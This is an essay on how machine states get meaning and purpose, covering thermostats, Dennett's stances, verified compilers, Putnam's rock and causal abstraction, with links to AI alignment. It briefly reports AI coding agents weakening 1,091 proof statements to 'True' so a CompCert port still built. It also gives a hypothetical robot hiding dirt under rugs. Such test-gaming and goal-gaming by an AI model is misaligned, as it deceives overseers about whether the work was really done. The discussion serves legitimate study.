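# When One Description Means Another, and Whether AI Systems Have Purposes

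## The question and the terms it needs

A theory of content explains why a thought, a word or a state of a machine is about one thing and not another. Philosophers developed such theories mainly for human minds and languages. The same question arises for computers, because engineers and users routinely describe them by what they represent, what they are for and what they are trying to do.

A household thermostat shows the difficulty. Suppose that its dial points to 20, that a newer model in the next room runs a program with the line `setpoint = 20`, and that a note on the door reads "Keep the room at 20 degrees". Most people would say that all three mean the same thing, but different facts make this true of each. The note's meaning depends on the conventions of English and on a writer who wanted a warm room. The line of code depends on the rest of the program, which must compare the number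 with a sensor reading and switch the boiler on or off. Renaming the variable `x` would not change the room's temperature. The numeral on the dial matters only to the person reading it. If someone painted over the 20 and wrote 68, for Fahrenheit, the thermostat would hold the same temperature.

The note, the line of code and the dial setting are all descriptions in the broad sense that each is a structured item someone can read as specifying something. An interpretation map is a rule that matches each part or state of one description to a part or state of another description, or of the world. Such maps are easy to invent; anyone can write down a rule that makes a dial setting of 20 stand for the number of the bus home. The hard part is saying what makes one map correct when so many are possible.

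### Translation, reference and goals

"Means" covers at least three relations, and the thermostat involves all of them. One holds between two descriptions, as when "the earth moves" means "la terra si muove". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, one may say that sentences translate each other if and only if they express the same proposition. A proposition is what a sentence states, and its truth conditions are the same in any language.

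Translation can succeed without connecting symbols to the world. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2003) describes classical semantics as a relation between a set of uninterpreted marks and a second domain that interprets them. But the second domain may itself need to be interpreted by a third, and so on. Rapaport, who defends the view that computers can think, ends the regress at a domain that a thinker understands just through practice in handling its marks, as a pupil can solve equations by rule without picturing a balance. On his view, contact with outside objects helps explain how thoughts correspond to things but adds nothing to a model of thinking itself. That may be adequate for algebra, but it is harder to accept for a thermostat, which is useful only if its states are related to the air in a particular room.

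Reference, the relation between a description and something in the world, can also be ambiguous. A person who points at a plate could be pointing at the plate itself, its colour, its shape or the clump of atoms inside it. The Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) uses this example and concludes that what the gesture refers to depends on the interests of whoever interprets it.

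In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) finds a similar looseness in the thermostat. With other inputs and outputs, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about a particular boiler only because a wire connects the two. Dennett then imagines engineers giving the device an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear, some facts about geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the mechanism could do without a change in its internal organisation, until in practice only one reading of its states is left. Dennett adds that an alternative reading, however far-fetched, always remains possible in principle.

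The third relation holds between a description and a state of affairs for someone or something to bring about. The note on the door specifies a warm room even when the room is at 12 degrees. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that a thermostat could stand in this relation too. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he ascribes to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not think that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". The internal structure of a sentence like "the room is too cold", he wrote, "is a part of our language, not its."

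McCarthy also proposed standards for a good ascription. The beliefs should be consistent and change reasonably with new information, the machine's behaviour should serve its goals given its beliefs, and if two ascriptions account for the same behaviour, the more economical one is better. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker never proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that it is like a very short message, which is why the tank and the train fit it so easily.

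### Direction of fit

A report that the room is at 20 degrees and an instruction to keep it there are about the same state of affairs, but philosophers say they differ in direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction because it should match the world, and it is false if it does not. A desire has a world-to-mind direction because it is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to commands.

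The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up word for word the same, so nobody could tell from the paper alone which was which. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes her as placing the mistake in the man's performance if his purchases don't match his list, but in the record if they don't match what the detective wrote. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) describes the difference in terms of the remedy, since the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list and the shopper by changing what is in the basket.

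Michael Smith tried to turn this into a test that mentions only causes and effects. Roughly, for any proposition *p*, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the subject has a perception with the content that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and to dispose the subject to bring *p* about. The thermostat's reading of 17 changes as the room warms, but its setting of 20 stays the same and keeps the boiler running. By Smith's test, the reading is belief-like and the setting desire-like.

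Sobel and Copp think the test fails for people. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The definition would therefore have to count only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate. Taking a perception to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition becomes circular. Desires are a problem too, since a fair-weather fan really wants her team to win but loses that desire when the team starts losing. These objections count against using Smith's pattern to define belief and desire, but the pattern can still be a rough guide for a device with one sensor and no way to discount its readings. The objections are more serious for a system that can discount its own inputs, because an investigator must decide which of its states count as evidence before finding out which states give way to evidence.

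### Content, purpose and the possibility of error

The content of a state or description is what it is about, including the conditions under which it is correct or satisfied. For example, the content of the thermostat's reading might be that the room is at 17 degrees. A state misrepresents if its content does not fit the facts. If someone holds a lit candle under the sensor in a freezing room, the thermostat goes into the state that usually accompanies a hot room.

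Any account of meaning has to allow for error, as when a candle near a thermostat's sensor puts it in its "too hot" state in a cool room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends both on the weather and on the belief's being about sunshine rather than, say, heat. Content sets a standard that the world may or may not meet. On the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever causes it. Both hot rooms and candles cause the thermostat's "too hot" state, so the state means "hot room or candle near the sensor" and is correct when only the candle is present. Every new cause of error widens the content to include that cause, so the state is correct whatever happens and makes no claim about what did happen. *Teleological Functionalism*, a dissertation, describes this as the standing problem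 for purely causal accounts, because content becomes massively disjunctive and error becomes impossible.

One remedy is to say that a state is about what *should* have caused it. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to explain this "should" in terms of natural facts. These theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

A system must also be able to fail to achieve its goal. If its goal were whatever outcome it produces, cutting a thermostat's wires to the furnace would give it the goal of a cold house. McCarthy still wanted to say that the disconnected thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this helps whoever comes to fix it. His "excuse" was that our language may distinguish a broken temperature control system from a certain collection of parts. This is a good excuse, but "broken" already implies a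 standard that the device fails to meet, and the laws of physics contain no such standard.

A function is what a part or device is supposed to do, by a standard it can fail to meet. The furnace wire's function is to carry a signal, even after the wire is cut. A goal is an outcome towards which a system selects its behaviour, as a chess program selects moves that lead towards checkmate. A doorstop has a function but no goal, because it doesn't select its behaviour. "Purpose" is the general word for both functions and goals. A purpose is derived if a thing has it only because someone else intends it, as when a householder uses a brick to hold a door open. It is original if the thing has it without any such intention. The usual candidate for a thing with an original purpose is the heart, which pumped blood long before anyone thought about what it was for.

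### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) approaches purposes through prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, he imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can use three strategies, which Dennett calls stances.

A player taking the physical stance would apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice for a computer, and people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine isn't plugged in.

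From the design stance, the player ignores the materials and predicts from the program. This assumes that each part performs its function, so a malfunction makes the prediction false. The parts can be as large as a strategy-generator or as small as a transistor.

According to Dennett, the best chess computers were already too complex by 1971 for even their designers to predict in this way. The only option left is the intentional stance, in which the player treats the machine as a rational agent and asks what the best move would be, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints (the rules and the position) and the information it has. The player then expects that move. This prediction assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. It will therefore fail when a program has a blind spot for a certain kind of attack, even if every circuit works.

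One person can use all three stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. In the 1971 paper, Dennett held that doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires are misplaced. His definition of an intentional system requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps explain and predict what it does, and the calculation is the same if we call them an information store and goal-specifications instead.

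Dennett holds that the stance applies only where it adds predictive power. One can treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but this predicts only that the lectern will stay put, which the audience already expected. Robert Nozick raised the opposite challenge, imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and for whom people would be as transparent as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett replies that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of finger and vocal cords, and the market responds to all of them in much the same way. Martians who predicted each movement without noticing what they had in common would miss a real pattern in the world.

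*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a similar but stricter condition, that saying what a system wants must unify facts that a physical description leaves separate. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those episodes, so "it wants food" meets this condition. An ordinary thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so saying what it wants unifies nothing that the wiring diagram doesn't already unify.

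### Whether a machine has purposes of its own

One of three broad answers is that a machine can have purposes as a matter of fact, whether or not anyone is observing it. Functionalists, who hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, can take this view of a computer that runs a sophisticated enough program.

Another answer is that a machine has purposes only relative to an interpreter. Dennett's wording in 1971 leans this way, since he said that whether a thing is an intentional system depends on the strategies an observer uses to predict its behaviour. Ten years later he had moved towards the factual view. He then held that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. He still allowed that two rival interpretations of one person might do about equally well, and he thought no further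 fact would then decide between them.

The remaining answer is that machines have purposes derived from those of their makers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a human being could carry out the steps of a program and still lack the relevant intentionality, the property of being about something. He concluded that any mechanism able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, applies the distinction between original and derived intentionality to the chess computer, which it says has at most derived intentionality that depends on that of its programmers. Whether anything has purposes that are not derived is disputed.

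The choice between these answers matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Suppose engineers train a robot to leave floors clean, find it sweeping dirt under the rugs, and say it has the wrong goal. If machines have goals as a matter of fact, the engineers are making a claim about the robot, perhaps that it aims at floors that *look* clean, and they can search its workings for evidence. If goals are relative to an interpreter, they are claiming that "looks clean" predicts the robot's behaviour better than "is clean". In a house without rugs, the two might predict it equally well. If the robot has only the purpose its makers gave it, its goal is clean floors, and the engineers have misdescribed the problem, because the robot has the right goal but is failing to achieve it.

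*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for alignment researchers, sides with the interpreter and recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, instead of whether it is one. This approach is enough to justify precautions against a machine that behaves as though it had a harmful goal. It is less helpful to someone who must decide which of two goals a machine has when both fit everything it has done so far, because the danger lies in situations where the two goals would lead to different behavior.

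Making progress there requires answering two questions. The first is whether causal patterns, meaning regularities in what causes a state and what that state causes, can determine what a designed agent's goal is about. The second is whether a purpose is like software, which can move from one machine to another and remain the same program. Software is easier to start with because compiler writers can state precisely when one description preserves the meaning of another.

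## How a compiled program keeps its meaning, and whether purposes are like software

A compiler is a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. Compilation is the clearest case of two descriptions meaning the same thing, because computer scientists have stated exactly what the translation must preserve and proved that some compilers preserve it.

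### From a loop to machine code

The following loop, in a language like C, adds up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```
total = 0;
i = 1;
while (i <= n) {
    total = total + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

A processor has no named variables, only a small number of storage slots called registers. A compiler might therefore turn the loop into these instructions, which the computer stores as binary numbers:

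```
      set r1 to 0
      set r2 to 1
test: compare r2 with r3
      if r2 is greater, jump to end
      add r2 to r1
      add 1 to r2
      jump to test
end:
```

The interpretation map sends `total` to r1, `i` to r2 and `n` to r3. It also pairs places in the two programs, such as the top of the loop and the line marked `test`. A source state consists of a place in the source program and the current values of its variables. It matches a machine state if the two programs are at paired places and each register holds the value of its variable. For example, if `n` is 3, then after one trip round the loop `total` is 1 and `i` is 2, and the machine is at `test` with 1, 2 and 3 in r1, r2 and r3.

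The translation is correct if it meets a simulation condition: whenever source state *s* matches machine state *t* and *s* steps to *s′*, *t* must reach some state *t′* that matches *s′*. The machine may need several steps to get there. Checking whether `i <= n` is one step in the source, but the machine compares and then jumps, and the state between the two has no counterpart in the source. If the programs also start in matching states, applying the condition repeatedly shows that they still match at the end, when `total` and r1 are both 6. The argument works for every value of `n`, including untested ones.

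Some translations remove steps, so the machine may stay in the same state while the source program takes a step. The proof must rule out a machine that does nothing forever while the source keeps running. Proofs commonly do this by giving each source state a number that falls with every skipped step and cannot go below zero.

The map also need not hold for every variable all the time. Once the loop has finished, nothing uses `i`, so a compiler may put something else in r2. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes how CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, handles this. If every variable always had to equal the content of its register, two variables could never use the same register at different times. The proof therefore requires equality only for live variables, which the program may still read before overwriting. Whether a mismatch counts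 as an error depends on what the rest of the program does with the value.

### What the correctness theorem claims

Leroy defines the meaning of a program by its observable behaviour. This includes whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for instance by reading past the end of an array, together with a record of its inputs and outputs. For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B that is not a case of going wrong, the theorem is:

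*Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B together imply C ⇓ B.*

The theorem is that if the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program C, and S runs with behaviour B, then C also runs with behaviour B. It guarantees nothing when the compiler reports an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It also guarantees nothing about a source program that goes wrong. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program will run normally.

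The theorem concerns only observable behaviour, so the compiler may change anything else. It could replace the whole loop with the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, and then no register would ever hold `i`.

The version of CompCert that Leroy describes translates C in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass preserves behaviour, so the whole sequence does too. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, 76% of which are the proof itself. CakeML, a subset of Standard ML, also has a verified compiler that other projects build on. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents a compiler to CakeML from Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their specifications. It proves that the Dafny program and the compiled CakeML program are equivalent "according to a notion of equivalence we define".

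A proof that a compiler preserves meaning relates two formal descriptions of a program under rules that people have stipulated for each language. Leroy thinks the most delicate thing a CompCert user must still trust may be the formal semantics, the definitions of what programs in the source and target languages do. No proof inside the system can show that these definitions agree with the official C standard or with what programmers expect, though expert review and testing can give reasonable confidence that they do.

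A recent translation of CompCert's proof shows how a formal statement can lose its intended meaning. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI coding agents to move the compiler's core from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the code had still built without errors. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one its authors wanted. The auditors found the errors by comparing the new statements with the originals.

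After compilation, a physical chip still has to run the machine code, which is a string of symbols. Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, argues that this step is different in kind from translating one language into another, because it relates symbols to physical states. Without some limit on how symbols may be mapped to physical states, even a rock might count as running the loop.

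### The case for treating purposes as software

The computer scientist Joscha Bach thinks that philosophers have paid too little attention to software. In the interview *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (2025), he describes software as a causal pattern, expressed in a different language from the one we use for transistors. The pattern affects the world without breaking any physical law, and it survives when electrons or transistors are replaced, as long as the new ones can sustain it. He thinks that minds are also patterns of this kind, since a brain can lose a neuron and train another to do its work. Money is another of his examples, because it can exist as coins, paper or entries in a computer.

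Functionalism is a philosophical version of this idea. Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, separates two claims that philosophers often treat as one. Functionalism is the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, roughly what its parts do and how they work together. Computationalism is the view that this organisation is computational. Together they lead to the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. The weak reading of this slogan is that the brain computes, and the strong reading is that it stores and executes programs as a desktop computer does, which would explain how it can switch between so many tasks.

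Bach's description and Piccinini's analysis extend naturally to goals, though neither is specifically about them. If a purpose is a piece of software, engineers might hope to find it in a machine, read it, copy it and replace it. How reasonable this hope is depends on which properties goals share with software.

### Different hardware, copying and explanation

A program can run on many kinds of hardware. *Misquoted No More* (2026) lists six processor architectures for which CakeML's verified compiler can produce code, including versions of ARM, MIPS and RISC-V. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that things with different physical make-ups can belong to the same kind. Goals seem to have this property too. A metal strip that bends as it warms, a digital controller and a person with a hand on the valve could each keep a room at 20 degrees. A contributor to *dialogue on what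 it means for something to have a function*, an online discussion among alignment researchers, compares purposes with algorithms for this reason, and expects the physical make-up of a purposeful thing to tell us little about its purpose. The contributor also thinks that purposes depend on context.

Some things are more multiply realisable than others. Coelho Mollo's *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* compares corkscrews with computers. A corkscrew can be metal, wood or plastic, but it must be rigid enough to pull a cork. A computation is medium-independent, meaning it requires only that the material's states can vary in the right ways. Beer cans could serve as binary digits if their presence or absence in a place had the right effects. A thermostat is closer to a corkscrew, because something has to detect heat and something has to supply it. Chess is closer to pure computation,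 because any set of distinguishable objects can serve as the pieces.

Software is also easy to copy. Bach's example is VS Code, a program for editing code, which a user can delete and later download again. A goal is harder to copy because, as Dennett pointed out, what a thermostat regulates depends on what it is connected to. A copy of its program preserves the rule "keep the reading at 20", but someone still has to connect the copy to a particular room or tank.

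Replacing a goal is easy when a programmer has written it as a separate part. Many chess programs combine a search routine, which looks ahead at possible moves, with a function that scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores and changes nothing else, the search will select moves that lead to defeat.

A neural network that learns to play chess may have no separate part that holds its goal. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, often by rewarding wins. The reward function belongs to the training program, and deleting it after training doesn't change the network. The network is easy to copy because its weights are a file, but replacing its goal would require finding the features of the weights that make it favour winning and changing them without damaging its ability to play. Engineers could instead retrain it with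 a different reward, though this might also change its abilities. They can also design a network to take its target as an input, as a navigation system takes coordinates, which makes the target easy to replace. Calling a system software therefore doesn't settle whether its goal can be swapped, because that depends on how the system is organised.

The last property is explanatory. In what Piccinini calls explanation by program execution, a system has a capacity because it executes a program for that capacity. He thinks a processor runs exactly one program at any given time, and that an expert can retrieve it and write it down instruction by instruction. This distinguishes executing a program from merely fitting a computational description. Cosmologists can model galaxies with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, but a galaxy doesn't execute the model.

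Piccinini also distinguishes executing a program from computing in general. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute a single function because of how it is built, while a universal Turing machine can compute any computable function because it treats some of the symbols on its tape as a program. In a trained network, an expert can retrieve the ordinary code that multiplies inputs by weights, but the same code would run a network that had learned to lose, which would differ in its weights. Even if the weights are called a program and the multiplying code its interpreter, a single weight usually has no effect that a programmer can look up, as an instruction in an ordinary program does. Reading the weights line by line would therefore not reveal a goal.

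### One program for chess and war

Jerry Fodor gave an example that challenges the idea that a purpose could be in code. As Rapaport (2015) recounts it in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, a computer simulating a game of chess and another simulating the 1967 Six Day War could go through exactly the same internal steps. The example comes from Fodor's article "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), which argues against the view that the meaning of a sentence is the procedure into which a mind or computer compiles it.

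A correctness theorem for the compiler would not help to tell a chess program from one about tanks in a desert. One source program might have a variable called `knight` where the other has `tank`, but compilation removes the names. If both programs compile to the same machine code, and that code behaves as each program specifies, the compiler has translated both correctly. The code alone does not determine whether a number in memory stands for a square on a board or a position in the desert.

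Rapaport gives a real case that comes close, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that can also solve Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. He also discusses the philosopher Michael Rescorla's example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it prints 5, which is correct in base 10. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. A machine that manipulates the numerals in the same way but uses base 13 would therefore give the wrong answer. Even whether a machine divides numbers correctly depends on which numbers its numerals stand for.

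A defender of purposes as software could reply that large programs rarely have two good readings. A chess program with a library of famous openings, for example, would make a strange model of a war. McCarthy's comparison with a long cryptogram makes the same point. This explains why the ambiguity seldom troubles programmers, but it doesn't explain why the first reading is correct. The chess program would still be about chess if someone discovered a war that fitted it perfectly.

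Another reply is to include the purpose in the algorithm. Rapaport contrasts an instruction of the form "do P" with one of the form "in order to accomplish goal G, do P". If algorithms have the second form, Fodor's machines run different algorithms, because one is for playing chess and the other for simulating a war. This keeps purposes within software only by adding them to its definition. The extra clause has to get its meaning from something other than the processor's steps, which would be the same without it.

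A more promising reply is that code has content when it is part of a larger system. A program that receives pictures of a chessboard and moves the pieces is connected to chess in ways that a war simulator is not. This reply concedes Fodor's point about code and relies on causes outside the program. In his original example, both machines only print symbols, so any connection to chess or war may depend entirely on the people who read the output.

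### A broken machine and a correct one

Saul Kripke's objection, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns error. Suppose an adding machine has a worn part and no longer carries digits from one column to the next. Given 47 and 38, it shows 75 instead of 85. An accountant would send the machine for repair. But a clerk who enciphers messages may need to add numbers without carrying, and then 75 is correct. A machine built for the clerk could give the same output as the broken one for every input.

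Nothing in the behaviour of the two machines shows that one is faulty. Kripke argued that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended it to follow. If the designer planned to make use of gears slipping, a slipping gear would be part of the machine's proper operation.

Opening the case may not show whether a machine is broken. The accountant's machine might contain a lever that turns without touching anything, while the clerk's has no such lever. That would be good evidence that somebody wanted the accountant's machine to carry. But a manufacturer might make cipher machines cheaply by filing down the part that carries in ordinary adding machines. The two machines could then be alike inside, even though only the accountant's is broken.

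An appeal to normal conditions has a similar problem. If we say that the accountant's machine computes ordinary addition because it would do so with its parts in good order, we assume the standard we are trying to explain, since "good order", like McCarthy's "broken", already implies it.

The same gap exists between a program and its specification. If a programmer writes `i < n` instead of `i <= n` in the summing loop, the result for `n` equal to 3 will be 3 instead of 6. A verified compiler will preserve this mistake. It is a mistake only because somebody wanted the last number included, since the revised loop correctly adds the numbers below `n`. Leroy's mathematics treats the specification as a separate condition on behaviour. If the source program satisfies the specification, the compiled program does too, but someone must supply the specification first. Rapaport recalls watching a robot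 drop a block that was not in the right place. Its program continued to execute "perfectly", although the robot had not done what its designers wanted.

Wiggershaus reports the view that these cases are typical of artefacts. The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner compares programs with coffee makers, which have both a physical structure and a function their designers gave them. On his view, a program's specification sets the standard for correctness and malfunction because people intend the program to meet it.

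### Computation as a function

Supporters of the mechanistic account of computation accept that error requires a standard beyond present behaviour, and they make this standard part of what computation is. They define a mechanism as a set of parts whose activities and organisation explain what the whole can do. Piccinini distinguishes a mechanism's functions from its accidental effects, such as the noise a refrigerator makes. A computing mechanism has the function of processing digits, which are states sorted into a finite number of types by their effects on the mechanism. Replacing one digit with another of the same type leaves the computation unchanged. Piccinini doesn't require digits to represent anything, so on his account Fodor's two machines can perform the same computation.

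Coelho Mollo gives three reasons for including functions in the account. Functions help make what a machine computes an objective matter. They keep weather systems, which scientists can model on a computer, from counting as computers themselves, because weather systems have no function they could fail to perform. And they explain miscomputation, because a machine can have the function of computing one rule while its parts follow another. The accountant's machine has the function of adding with carrying, so it miscomputes when it shows 75, whereas the clerk's machine has a different function and computes correctly. Some philosophers, including Joe Dewhurst, have tried to do without such functions. Coelho Mollo objects that there are indefinitely many ways to map physical events onto computational rules, so something has to select the rule that counts.

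He also raises a problem for his own view. Theories of function usually appeal to physical effects. On these theories, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood keeps animals alive. But computation is supposed to be independent of physical material, so it is unclear how anything could acquire the function of computing. For manufactured computers, he answers that designers first plan the logic gates and memory without specifying the material, then choose materials that can carry out the plan. The designers' intentions about this plan give the machine its function. Nobody designed brains, so he needs a different answer for them, which he thinks requires a version of functionalism about cognition.

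If the mechanistic account is right, explaining purposes as software gets the order backwards, because to say that a machine is running a particular program is already to say what it is supposed to do. Software therefore cannot be the source of all purpose. But computing is a very limited function. Fodor's two machines could share the function of processing certain digits by certain rules, while one also had the function of entertaining chess players and the other of training officers. None of these functions would by itself show that a machine has a goal, since a pocket calculator has the function of adding but does not select its behaviour to reach any outcome.

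The account also applies unevenly to a trained network. Its designers have a plan for the code that multiplies inputs by weights, so a chip that multiplies wrongly has miscomputed by that plan's standard, but they have no similar plan for the rule the finished weights embody. When a network trained on chess makes a terrible move, every multiplication may have been correct. The move is then an error only by some other standard, such as what the designers hoped the network would do or what training selected it to do.

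## What stops a rock from counting as running every program

A compiled program keeps the meaning of its source because a map pairs their states and preserves every step. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such maps are too easy to find. He claimed to prove that every ordinary object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, we learn nothing about a machine when we are told that it runs a particular program, such as one for pursuing a goal.

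### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's proof is about finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. It assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state at two different times. Putnam's reason was that outside radiation and gravity keep changing the object slightly.

The summing loop with `n` fixed at 3 can serve as the program. It reaches the top of the loop four times, with different values of `total` and `i` each time. Now divide four minutes in the life of a rock into one-minute stages, and let A, B, C and D stand for the range of physical states the rock passes through in each minute. The interpretation map is a table:

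| Time | State of the rock | `total` | `i` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 12:01 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 12:02 | C | 3 | 3 |
| 12:03 | D | 6 | 4 |

The rock goes from A to B, and the loop goes from the first pair of values to the second. The later steps match too, so under this map the rock has added 1, 2 and 3 to get 6.

The same four minutes can be mapped to any other program. If the program makes a light flash on, off, on, off, the map sends "A or C" to on and "B or D" to off. Putnam's example was a machine that alternates between two states for seven minutes.

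Searle made a similar but less detailed claim, that under the right interpretation his wall runs the word processor WordStar. He concluded that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" (quoted in Shagrir (2006), *Why we view the brain as a computer*). On this view, observers assign computations to objects rather than discover them there.

### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that running a program depends on what would have happened under other conditions as well as on what did happen. If a cloud had cooled the rock at 12:01, it might have gone from A to some state that isn't in the table, whereas a working processor would still have gone from 0 to 1. The table also has no entries for `n` equal to 5. A program specifies what follows from each of its states, but Putnam's map covers only the states in a trace, the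 record of a single run.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop argues only for the smaller claim that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited time. As the title suggests, he doesn't think unrealised possibilities matter as much as Chalmers says.

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Anything that contains a clock and a dial can meet it, provided the clock goes through its states reliably whatever the conditions and the dial stays where someone sets it. In the map, the dial stands for `n` and the clock for the number of trips round the loop. With the dial at 3 and the clock at 2, the map gives a `total` of 3. If someone had set the dial to 5 instead, the map would have given the right values for that run too. Further dial settings can stand for any states the loop never reaches. This makes all the "would have"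 statements true, even though neither the clock nor the dial does any addition.

It is harder for a rock to count as running a program that takes inputs while it runs, because a clock does the same thing whatever the input is. But Chalmers finds that a device can still count as running such a program if it has a dial, keeps a record of all its inputs, and gives the right outputs. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If the first machine also had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would implement the prime tester by this definition.

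Chalmers proposes requiring states to have parts. In the compiled loop, the registers for `total` and `i` contain 1 and 2 after one trip, so the next total will be 3. If an engineer changes the first register to 10 and leaves the other alone, the next total will be 12. The clock and dial have no part that holds `total`, so nobody could make this change to them. Chalmers requires each variable to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the program specifies for every combination of values.

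A fake could still pass, but each of its parts would have to record the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. No real rock or wall holds records anywhere near that long. Chalmers thinks even a fake that large would not really be running the program. He suggests requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each kind of transition, but he leaves the details open.

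The reply defeats Putnam's claim about ordinary rocks, but it does not show that each machine runs only one program. Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement several automata, and Shagrir adds that even very simple devices can implement very different ones at the same time. Chalmers holds that whether a system implements a given automaton is objective, although an observer may choose which of the true descriptions to use.

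### Swapping the states of a neural network

Chalmers also worried that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place. This worry is more serious for neural networks, which usually spread a piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network implements therefore use causal abstraction, a more flexible version of his test.

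*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must indicate whether the same relation, sameness or difference, holds within each pair. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs, as with two circles and two stars, or differ in both pairs, as with a circle and a square in one and a star and a moon in the other. One algorithm for the task compares the left pair, compares the right pair, and then checks whether the two results agree.

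Suppose a network solves this task, and a researcher thinks that part of its internal state records whether the left pair matches. The researcher runs the network on two circles and two stars, then on a circle, a square and two stars. They then repeat the first run, but partway through they replace the suspected part of the state with its value from the second run. In the algorithm, this would change the left result to "different" and leave the right result as "same", so the answer would become no. If the network also answers no, although the input still shows two circles, that is evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They call this proportion the interchange intervention accuracy.

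Researchers first apply an alignment map to find the right part of the state. The state of a layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, which we can picture as a point in space. An alignment map can be a rotation, which turns the axes so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which no set of neurons in a network trained on this task matched the algorithm's variables, but coordinates in a rotated space did. A computer finds the rotation by repeatedly adjusting it until swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

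### With complicated maps, every network passes

A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
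- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a layer's state contains enough information to identify the input, and there is always some state that produces the desired output. A complicated enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do after a swap and output a state that makes the network do the same. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, or fitting the particular examples rather than the pattern behind them.

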